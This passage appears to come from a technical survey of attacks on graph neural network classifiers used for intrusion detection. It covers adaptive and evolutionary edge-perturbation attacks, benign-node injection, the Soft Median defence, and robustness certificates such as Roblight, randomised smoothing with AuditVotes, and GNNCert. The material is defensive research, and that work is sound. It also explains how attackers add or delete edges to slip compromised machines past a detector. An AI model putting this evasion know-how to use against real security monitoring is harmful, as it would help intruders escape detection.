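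For the largest graphs, the Soft Median was tested in PPRGo, a model that selects the most relevant nodes for each prediction and combines them in one step. On a network of 111 million papers, the attacker could change a number of edges equal to a quarter of the target's degree. The attack changed the predictions for about 90% of the targets without the Soft Median and 30% with it. On a graph of 2.4 million products, with a limit of half the degree, the Soft Median cut the attack's success rate from 90% to 1%.

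These budgets favour a robust average. If the attacker adds half as many edges as a node already has, the new neighbours make up a third of the total. A budget of twice the node's degree would have tested a majority of benign neighbours.

Another weakness of the attacks on Cora-ML was that the researchers designed them against an ordinary graph convolutional network and then applied the same altered graphs to every defence. However, they also attacked the Soft Median directly, and warned that it could give a false sense of robustness.

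### Attacks designed for each defence

Most other defences had been tested only against attacks designed for a different model. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* reviewed 49 papers that proposed defences and found that almost none had used adaptive attacks, which are designed for the defence being tested. It chose seven well-known defences, including the Soft Median with diffusion, before running any experiments, and designed an attack for each. It also tuned the defences to be as robust as possible without losing ordinary accuracy, so that poor settings would not make a defence look worse than it was.

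To compare results across budgets, they plotted each model's accuracy $c(b)$ against the budget $b$ and measured the area above the accuracy $a$ of a model that ignores edges:

$$\int_0^{b_0} \left(c(b) - a\right)\,db.$$

The integral stops at $b_0$, where the two accuracies meet, because beyond that budget the defender would do better to ignore the graph. For attacks on single nodes, they used the whole area under the curve.

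On average, the adaptive attacks lowered these scores by 40% compared with the usual attacks. Almost half of the defences were less robust than an ordinary graph convolutional network tuned in the same way, and most of the others were little better. The robust average and GRAND, a defence that randomly hides features during training, kept an advantage in some settings, but a smaller one than their developers had reported.

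The worst failure was SVD-GCN, which simplifies the graph to its broadest patterns of connection before classifying nodes. This removes most of the edges that Nettack adds. An adaptive attack can be limited to edges that survive the simplification, many of which lead to well-connected nodes. With 2% of the edges changed, accuracy on Cora-ML fell below 24%.

Adaptive attacks on the Soft Median relied unusually heavily on deleting edges. This makes sense because the defence gives dissimilar new neighbours little weight, and deleting an original neighbour also brings the attacker closer to a majority. Benign-node injection only adds edges, so it cannot exploit the defence's vulnerability to deletions.

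No single altered graph could have exposed all of these weaknesses. When the researchers also tested each model against the attacks designed for the others, the attack designed for that model did the most damage in 15 of 16 cases. They published their altered graphs as a minimum test for new defences. A defence that fails the test is not robust, but one that passes may still fail against an attack designed for it.

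Developing an initial attack took about half an hour for one defence and three days for SVD-GCN, so a developer who reports only standard attacks has often skipped a fairly quick check.

### Searching without gradients

Most adaptive attacks use gradients to choose edges. A gradient estimates the effect of a very small change in an edge's weight, but an edge is either present or absent, and adding it can have the opposite effect from the one estimated. Two edges that would each be harmful alone can also cancel each other out.

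*EvA* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses an evolutionary search. It starts with many random sets of edge changes, keeps those that most reduce the model's accuracy, and combines and randomly alters them to produce the next generation. The search needs only the model's predictions, so it adapts to any defence without modification.

Averaged over the experiments, EvA lowered accuracy by about 11 percentage points more than the best earlier attack. On Cora-ML, with a budget of 10% of the edges around the attacked nodes, it reduced a graph convolutional network's accuracy to 42.0%, while PR-BCD, the best gradient attack, reduced it to 58.5%. Conclusions drawn in 2021 or 2022 about which models were robust were therefore based on attacks much weaker than the worst case.

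The gain came largely from the choice of objective. Dai and colleagues used a similar search in 2018, but scored each set of changes by the model's average error, which can reward an attack for making an already wrong prediction even more wrong. A version of EvA without its main improvements left the model with 76.9% accuracy at the 10% budget. Scoring the changes by accuracy instead lowered this to 48.3%.

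Against a single target node, PR-BCD did better with a budget of one edge and EvA did better with two or more. With ten changes allowed on Cora-ML, PR-BCD failed to flip 16 nodes and EvA failed to flip two. A test of several added edges can therefore understate an attacker's chances more than a test of one edge, because the search has to find a combination of edges.

The Soft Median held up comparatively well against EvA. With a budget of about 5%, EvA pushed many models, including some defended ones, below the accuracy of a model that ignores edges. It needed at least 20% to do the same to the Soft Median. EvA was still much more effective than PR-BCD against the Soft Median.

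EvA also needs a very large number of the model's predictions, which an outsider who never sees the detector's output could not obtain.

### Better text features

The older tests used simple word features. In *Robustness in Text-Attributed Graph Learning*, Lei, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked whether defences would rank differently with features from a language model. They used ten datasets of papers, web pages, social media accounts and products, all of which included the nodes' original text.

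The table shows accuracy with features from the language model RoBERTa, before and after an attack that changed 20% of the edges. GNNGuard is the similarity filter that Ngo and colleagues also tested, and RUNG is a newer robust aggregation method.

| Model | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed | WikiCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph convolutional network | 87.8 → 73.3 | 75.6 → 62.7 | 88.8 → 82.9 | 84.9 → 31.5 |
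| Soft Median with diffusion | 85.4 → 80.0 | 75.7 → 70.5 | 90.8 → 87.4 | 83.5 → 81.4 |
| GNNGuard | 83.6 → 83.6 | 74.0 → 74.0 | 90.2 → 90.1 | 83.0 → 83.0 |
| RUNG | 84.9 → 84.6 | 73.3 → 73.3 | 90.7 → 90.7 | 84.4 → 82.7 |

The Soft Median lost much less accuracy than the ordinary network, and the difference was very large on WikiCS, a graph of Wikipedia articles. But GNNGuard, one of the simplest defences, lost almost none. With the older word features, its accuracy on Cora had fallen from 82.3% to 67.2%. RoBERTa's features separate similar from dissimilar papers more clearly, so a similarity filter such as GNNGuard can remove more of the false edges.

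The attack made that job easier because Lei and colleagues planned it on an ordinary graph convolutional network with the older features, then applied the altered graphs to every model. They also tried an attack that could only change edges between nodes above a chosen level of similarity. This attack damaged GNNGuard most when that level was close to GNNGuard's own threshold, so the near-perfect results in the table do not hold against an attacker who accounts for the filter.

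In another test, closer to benign-node injection, the researchers added 60 new papers to Cora, each with about 17 edges and text generated by a language model. With the older word features, the attack reduced the graph convolutional network's accuracy from 86.0% to 59.3%. The Soft Median scored 80.9%, about the same as its 80.6% on the original graph. With RoBERTa features, even the undefended network scored 85.4% under attack, which suggests that the attack worked mainly against the features it was designed for.

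This is good evidence that a robust average can tolerate a moderate number of injected neighbours. If all the new edges went to the roughly 540 test papers, each gained about two neighbours on average. A typical Cora paper already has four, so original neighbours would still have been the majority for most papers.

The Soft Median has results for only seven of the ten datasets, because the researchers left out models that ran out of memory or did not scale. Its low theoretical complexity evidently does not guarantee that every implementation can handle a large graph.

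### A model that ignores the edges

The simplest complete defence against added edges is to ignore all edges. A multilayer perceptron, an ordinary neural network that classifies each node from its own features alone, gives the same prediction however many benign neighbours are added.

An edge-free model is less accurate than a graph neural network when nobody is attacking. On the graph of 2.4 million products, it is about 60% accurate, and Geisler and colleagues had to change roughly 2% of the edges before graph neural networks did worse. In the synthetic graphs that Gosch and colleagues generated, the loss of accuracy from ignoring edges was large when the features were weak and small when they were strong.

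A filter that removes many edges moves a model part of the way towards this baseline. Lei and colleagues developed Guardual, a stricter version of GNNGuard that filters more heavily after training. On a graph of computer products, Guardual was 77.4% accurate without an attack and 71.3% with one, compared with 89.2% and 55.1% for the ordinary graph convolutional network. On accuracy alone, Guardual is the better choice only if the graph is under an attack of this strength more than about 42% of the time.

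For an intrusion detector, that calculation is too favourable to the ordinary network, because the nodes with misleading neighbours are likely to be the compromised ones. These nodes matter out of proportion to their small share of the graph.

Relying on a node's own features creates another weakness. Lei and colleagues rewrote the text of 40% of the test nodes to suggest a wrong label. One of their models, a fine-tuned language model that reads a node's text and the text of up to six neighbours, had resisted added edges well. After the rewriting, its accuracy fell from 76.2% to 43.8% on Citeseer and from 87.8% to 51.5% on WikiCS. A model with the same initial accuracy that used only the node's own text and misclassified every rewritten node would have fallen to about 46% and 53%. The language model therefore seems to have made little use of the neighbours on these two datasets, although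 it did better on PubMed.

The ordinary graph convolutional network, with the older word features, fell only from 81.9% to 78.5% on WikiCS under the same attack, because the neighbours' text made up for the false text. Like the language model, the random forest that judged each network flow separately was vulnerable when attackers altered the flows' own features. A detector that ignores edges therefore makes sense only where a compromised machine cannot easily disguise its own behaviour.

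## Proving that no permitted edge can change a prediction

A failed attack shows only that one search found no harmful change. A better search may still find one, as the evolutionary search EvA did on Cora-ML where gradient attacks had failed. A certificate is a proof that no change within a stated budget alters a prediction, so no future attack within that budget can succeed.

A successful attack gives an upper bound on the smallest number of edges that can change a prediction, and a certificate gives a lower bound. If an attack changes a label with five edges and a certificate guarantees that adding up to two edges cannot change it, the smallest number is three, four or five.

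### What a certificate states

Let $\mathcal{B}(G)$ be the set of graphs that the attacker can make from $G$ within the budget. A certificate for node $v$ and classifier $f$ states that

$$f(G')_v = f(G)_v \quad \text{for every } G' \in \mathcal{B}(G).$$

A certificate applies to one trained model, one prediction and one set of permitted changes. It does not guarantee that the prediction is correct, so a compromised machine that the model already labels benign can also have one. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of nodes whose predictions are both correct and certified.

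A deployed detector receives a graph that may already contain the attacker's edges. If it labels a machine benign with a certified budget of 20 edges, it would also have labelled the machine benign before the attack, provided the attacker changed no more than 20. An attacker can also target the certificates by using EvA to search for changes that leave fewer predictions certified.

The dilution formula for one layer of averaging already gives a small certificate. The compromised node has three suspicion scores averaging 0.8, and the threshold is 0.5. If no machine it could contact scores below 0.1, its average score after $k$ additions is at least $(2.4 + 0.1k)/(3+k)$, which stays above the threshold for two additions but not for three. The node therefore has a certified budget of two edges, regardless of how many machines the attacker can choose from. If the attacker can also create machines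 with scores as low as 0, the certified budget falls to one.

### The certificates of 2019

Zügner and Günnemann (2019) published the first certificates for graph neural networks in *Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks*. The certificates covered changes to features, with every edge fixed. The attacker could flip a limited number of binary features at each node and a limited total across the target's receptive field.

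The network's nonlinear steps make the exact worst case hard to compute. Zügner and Günnemann replaced each step with looser linear constraints, which give a lower bound on the classification margin. If the bound is positive, the label is safe. If it isn't, the same calculation produces a set of changes, and running the real network on them may show that the node is vulnerable. The method can't show whether some nodes are safe or vulnerable. Training the network to raise the bound made it up to four times as robust.

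In the same year, Bojchevski and Günnemann certified edge changes, including additions, for models based on personalised PageRank. Imagine a walker who starts at node $v$, follows a random edge with probability $\alpha$ at each step, and otherwise jumps back to $v$. The share of time the walker spends at node $u$, written $\pi_v(u)$, is the weight of $u$ in the prediction for $v$. The margin between labels $y$ and $c$ is

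$$\sum_u \pi_v(u)\,(H_{u,y} - H_{u,c}),$$

where $H$ holds the scores that the model computes from each node's own features. A new edge redirects the walker but leaves $H$ unchanged, so the attacker's problem is to send the walker to nodes whose features count against the label.

This problem has an efficient exact solution if the only limits are on the edges changed at each node. At each node, the algorithm picks the changes that help the attacker most. It then recomputes the walk and repeats until nothing improves. With 10,000 changeable edges, it took a few rounds and a few seconds. A limit on the total number of changes makes the problem NP-hard, so for that case Bojchevski and Günnemann compute a lower bound on the margin. They also found that a smaller $\alpha$, which keeps the walker closer to $v$, let them certify more nodes and lowered accuracy by at most half a percentage point.

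### Exact verification by search

Most graph neural networks lack this linear structure. In *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing*, Lu, Tan and Benedikt (2025) use a tool called Roblight to verify ordinary message-passing networks exactly. Deciding whether a harmful set of edges exists is NP-complete, even for one fixed two-layer network, so any known exact method can take exponential time in the worst case. Earlier tools translated the question into a large optimisation problem and passed it to a general-purpose solver. Roblight instead runs its own search, guided by a fast check that may return "unknown".

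At the start, every edge that the attacker may change is marked as unknown. The search then repeats three steps:

1. Put all the unknown edges back to their original state and run the network. If the label has changed, the search has found an attack and stops.
2. Compute bounds on the scores that hold however the unknown edges are settled. If they rule out a change of label, close this branch.
3. Otherwise pick an unknown edge, preferably near the target, and split the search in two. In one branch the edge changes, which uses up one unit of the budget, and in the other it stays as it was.

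If every branch closes without an attack, the label has a certificate.

The bounds in step 2 pass through the network one layer at a time. Each layer computes

$$h_v^{(k)} = \text{ReLU}\left(W_1 h_v^{(k-1)} + W_2\,\text{AGGREGATE}\{h_u^{(k-1)} : u \in N(v)\} + b\right),$$

where $W_1$, $W_2$ and $b$ are learned and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Let $S$ hold the values of the neighbours whose edges are certain and $U$ those of the possible neighbours. For a lower bound these are themselves lower bounds from the previous layer, and for an upper bound they are upper bounds.

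| Aggregation | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | $\sum_S s + \sum_U \min(u,0)$ | $\sum_S s + \sum_U \max(u,0)$ |
| Max, with $S$ not empty | $\max S$ | $\max(S \cup U)$ |
| Mean | Lowest average of $S$ with any number of the smallest values in $U$ | Highest average of $S$ with any number of the largest values in $U$ |

When the bounds pass through a learned matrix, a negative weight swaps the roles of the lower and upper bounds. After the last layer, the label is safe if the lower bound for the predicted class is at least as high as the upper bound for every other class. (The paper prints this inequality the wrong way round, and its lower bound for the mean has a maximum in place of a minimum.)

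A two-layer averaging example shows why the bounds need a search. The compromised node has two neighbours, and each of these three nodes averages over three values, all 0.8. A benign node B and its nine neighbours all score 0.1. The attacker may add one edge, from B to one of the three suspicious nodes.

In the first layer, each suspicious node's score could fall to $(2.4 + 0.1)/4 = 0.625$, and B's score can't fall below 0.1. The second-layer bound assumes that all three suspicious nodes have fallen to 0.625 and that B is also a neighbour of the compromised node, so the bound is $(3 \times 0.625 + 0.1)/4 = 0.49$. No permitted graph produces a score this low, but the check returns "unknown" because the bound is below the threshold of 0.5.

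The search then splits on the edge from B to the compromised node. If the edge is present, the budget is used up, and running the network gives 0.60. If it is absent, the compromised node stays at 0.8 in the first layer and the bound rises to $(0.8 + 2 \times 0.625)/3 = 0.68$. The label cannot change in either branch, so it is safe from one edge, although two benign neighbours like B would flip it.

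Roblight also saves time by recomputing only the nodes that a change affects. For sum and mean aggregation, it multiplies by the learned matrix before aggregating, which tightens the bounds because each possible neighbour then counts as either wholly present or absent. All the improvements together cut the average time with sum aggregation from 5.1 seconds to 0.002 seconds on the Cora cases that every version of the tool could solve.

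### Which Cora labels survive deletions

Lu and colleagues tested four-layer networks with 32 numbers per node on all 2,708 papers in Cora. The attacker could only delete edges. The table shows the share of papers whose labels Roblight proved safe.

| Deletions allowed | Sum | Max | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.5% | 80.5% | 80.2% |
| 2 | 65.6% | 68.3% | 67.1% |
| 5 | 54.3% | 57.2% | 53.9% |
| 10 | 53.6% | 56.1% | 52.6% |

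The shares level off because the average paper in this directed version of Cora has only two incoming edges, so there is soon little left to delete. A single deletion could flip the predictions for about a fifth of the papers, compared with the 14% that Chen and colleagues found by trying every deletion on a two-layer network. The extra layers here put more edges within the attacker's reach, which may explain the higher share, but the training and the treatment of edge direction also differed.

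With mean aggregation, Roblight settled all 10,832 combinations of paper and budget in an average of 0.11 seconds each. GNNev, an earlier exact tool, settled 7,473 within the five-minute limit, averaging 24 seconds each. Roblight is fastest when an attack exists, because step 1 usually finds it almost immediately.

### Checking one node and checking a whole graph

To certify a node's label in an $L$-layer network, a tool can ignore everything more than $L$ hops away. The remaining region, the node's receptive field, can only shrink if the attacker is limited to deleting edges, but added edges can bring any node into it. There are about 1.2 quadrillion ways to choose five new neighbours for one Cora paper, and the attacker could also add edges elsewhere in the receptive field. Roblight accepts additions, but Lu and colleagues did not test them at the node level.

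For a graph-level classifier, Roblight certifies the label with the highest score in

$$W\sum_{v} h_v^{(L)} + b,$$

where the sum readout covers every node in the graph. A change anywhere can therefore matter, and the tool has to keep bounds for every node at every layer. The bounds also become looser as they add up. In a one-layer network that sums or averages neighbours, an added edge changes the representations of at most two nodes, but bounds calculated node by node let all 20 nodes of a graph reach their worst values at once.

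Lu and colleagues did allow edge additions in their graph-level tests, which used much smaller graphs. The molecules in MUTAG average 18 nodes, and the proteins in ENZYMES average 33. The attacker could make up to one, two or five changes, and some tests also set a smaller maximum for each node. Up to five changes can turn an 18-node graph into about 680 million different graphs.

| Aggregation | MUTAG, proved safe | ENZYMES, proved safe | Average time on ENZYMES |
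|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 5.1% | 4.4% | 3.7 seconds |
| Max | 0.3% | 3.2% | 0.5 seconds |
| Mean | 19.9% | 7.8% | 8.6 seconds |

The shares are averages over six combinations of limits, and the times exclude the few cases that Roblight could not settle in ten minutes. The shares are far below those for Cora, but the Cora attacker could not add edges, so the difference doesn't show that graph-level classifiers are more fragile. In 2025, Lu and colleagues knew of no exact results for networks with more than four layers or more than 32 numbers per node.

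### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing can handle larger networks because it uses only their outputs. It makes many random copies of the graph, adding each missing edge with probability $p_+$ and deleting each existing one with probability $p_-$. The network labels the node in every copy, and the most common label becomes the prediction. The certificate applies to this majority vote, not to a single run of the network. Geisler and colleagues used this technique to measure how many added edges the Soft Medoid provably withstood.

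The proof depends on how little an attacker can change the distribution of random graphs. To certify against added edges, *AuditVotes* (Lai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds each missing edge with probability $p_+ = 0.2$ and deletes each existing edge with probability $p_- = 0.6$. An edge missing from the real graph therefore appears in 20% of the random graphs, and this rises to 40% if the attacker adds it to the real graph.

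Suppose that 90% of the votes are for "malicious" before the attack. In the worst case, these votes come from all the random graphs without the new edge, which make up 80% of the total, and from half of those with it. After the attack, the same graphs make up $0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.8$ of the total. So at least 80% of the votes are still for "malicious", whatever the network and whichever edge the attacker adds.

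For $r$ added edges, the method groups the random graphs by the number $i$ of new edges they contain. The share of graphs in group $i$ before and after the attack is

$$q_i = \binom{r}{i} 0.2^i\, 0.8^{r-i}, \qquad q_i' = \binom{r}{i} 0.4^i\, 0.6^{r-i}.$$

If the leading label has a share $p_A$ of the votes, its lowest possible share after the attack is

$$\min_{s} \sum_i s_i q_i' \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i s_i q_i = p_A, \quad 0 \le s_i \le 1,$$

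where $s_i$ is the share of group $i$ that votes for it. The minimum puts as many of these votes as possible in the groups with the fewest new edges, because those groups shrink most. A similar calculation gives the runner-up's highest possible share, and the label has a certificate if it still leads. With two labels, the formulas give these budgets:

| Votes for "malicious" | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 99% |
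|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added edges certified | 0 | 1 | 3 | 8 | 25 |

The true vote shares are unknown, so Lai and colleagues estimate them from 10,000 random graphs and use cautious limits, set at a significance level of 0.1%. The certificate therefore has a small chance of being wrong, unlike an exact proof.

### Repairing the random graphs

The noise that makes the proof possible also obscures the graph's real structure. Cora-ML has 2,810 papers and 7,981 edges in this study. With $p_+ = 0.2$, each random copy gains nearly 790,000 false edges and loses 60% of the real ones. The vote was only 14% accurate, about the same as guessing among seven topics.

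AuditVotes repairs each random graph before it is passed to the network. Its best version uses the nodes' features to learn which pairs are likely to be linked, then removes unlikely edges and adds likely ones, in numbers that match the expected noise. The proof holds for any network, so it also holds for the repair step and the network together. The table gives certified accuracy against added edges.

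| Dataset | Nodes | Without repair, 20 edges | With repair, 0 edges | 5 edges | 10 edges | 20 edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 2,810 | 14.0% | 75.0% | 72.7% | 71.9% | 71.2% |
| Citeseer | 2,110 | 14.7% | 70.9% | 70.9% | 70.9% | 70.9% |
| PubMed | 19,717 | Out of memory | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |

Training and certification on Cora-ML took about nine minutes. The repair step saved some time because the network then had sparser graphs to process.

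The Citeseer and PubMed results look almost too good. If adding 20 edges doesn't reduce certified accuracy at all, predictions on the repaired graphs probably depend much more on the features than on the real edges. The certified models therefore need to outperform a model that ignores edges, and they probably share its weakness in detecting a compromised machine whose features look ordinary.

AuditVotes can also discard the network's low-confidence votes. An attack can change which votes are discarded, so the certificate can fail, although Lai and colleagues state that it holds with any such filter. Suppose a network votes "malicious" whenever a certain edge is missing and "benign" whenever it is present, and the filter keeps 60% of the "malicious" votes and all of the "benign" ones. Before the attack, 80% of the votes are "malicious", and filtering reduces that share to $0.48/(0.48+0.2)$,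 or 71%, which is enough for the theorem to certify one added edge. After the attacker adds that edge, 60% of the votes are "malicious", but filtering reduces that share to $0.36/(0.36+0.4)$, or 47%, and the label flips. The accuracies in the table don't use the filter.

### Certificates for new nodes

Roblight, the PageRank certificate and the smoothing in AuditVotes all cover edge additions, but only between existing nodes. A defender could add isolated placeholder nodes before certifying the graph, but would have to set their features in advance, and an attacker would choose different features.

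Another kind of vote can cover new nodes. GNNCert, an earlier method that Lai and colleagues also tested, assigns every edge to one of $T$ groups, builds a subgraph from each group and lets each subgraph cast one vote. Changing an edge affects only one subgraph. If the leading label has $N_A$ votes and the runner-up $N_B$, then $r$ changes cannot reverse the result as long as

$$N_A - N_B > 2r.$$

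This certificate has no sampling error and is very fast, but $T$ limits how many changes it can certify. With 20 subgraphs on Cora-ML, certified accuracy fell from 65.1% for seven changes to 5.7% for ten.

One version of a successor, AGNNCert, divides up the nodes instead, so an injected node appears in only one subgraph. On a graph of 2.4 million Amazon products and 62 million edges, with 100 subgraphs, it had a certified accuracy of 83.5% at every budget up to 30. Training took 57 minutes and testing took about two and a half minutes. It is the only method here that covers benign-node injection with new nodes as well as existing ones.

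### Certified budgets and real connections

At the noise level in the table, smoothing on Cora-ML cannot certify more than 48 added edges, even if the vote is unanimous. The replayed attack on ProvFusion added more than that per malicious entity. The limit also applies to edges added anywhere in the graph, because smoothing's random edges bring almost every node into the target's receptive field. Adding one benign flow to each of the Neris botnet's compromised endpoints takes 13,755 edges, all of which count toward the limit.

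More noise or more subgraphs would raise the limit, but each vote would then be based on less of the real graph. A certificate for 20 edges is therefore useful mainly where something outside the model limits the attacker to about that many, such as a firewall that restricts new connections or a fee for each payment.
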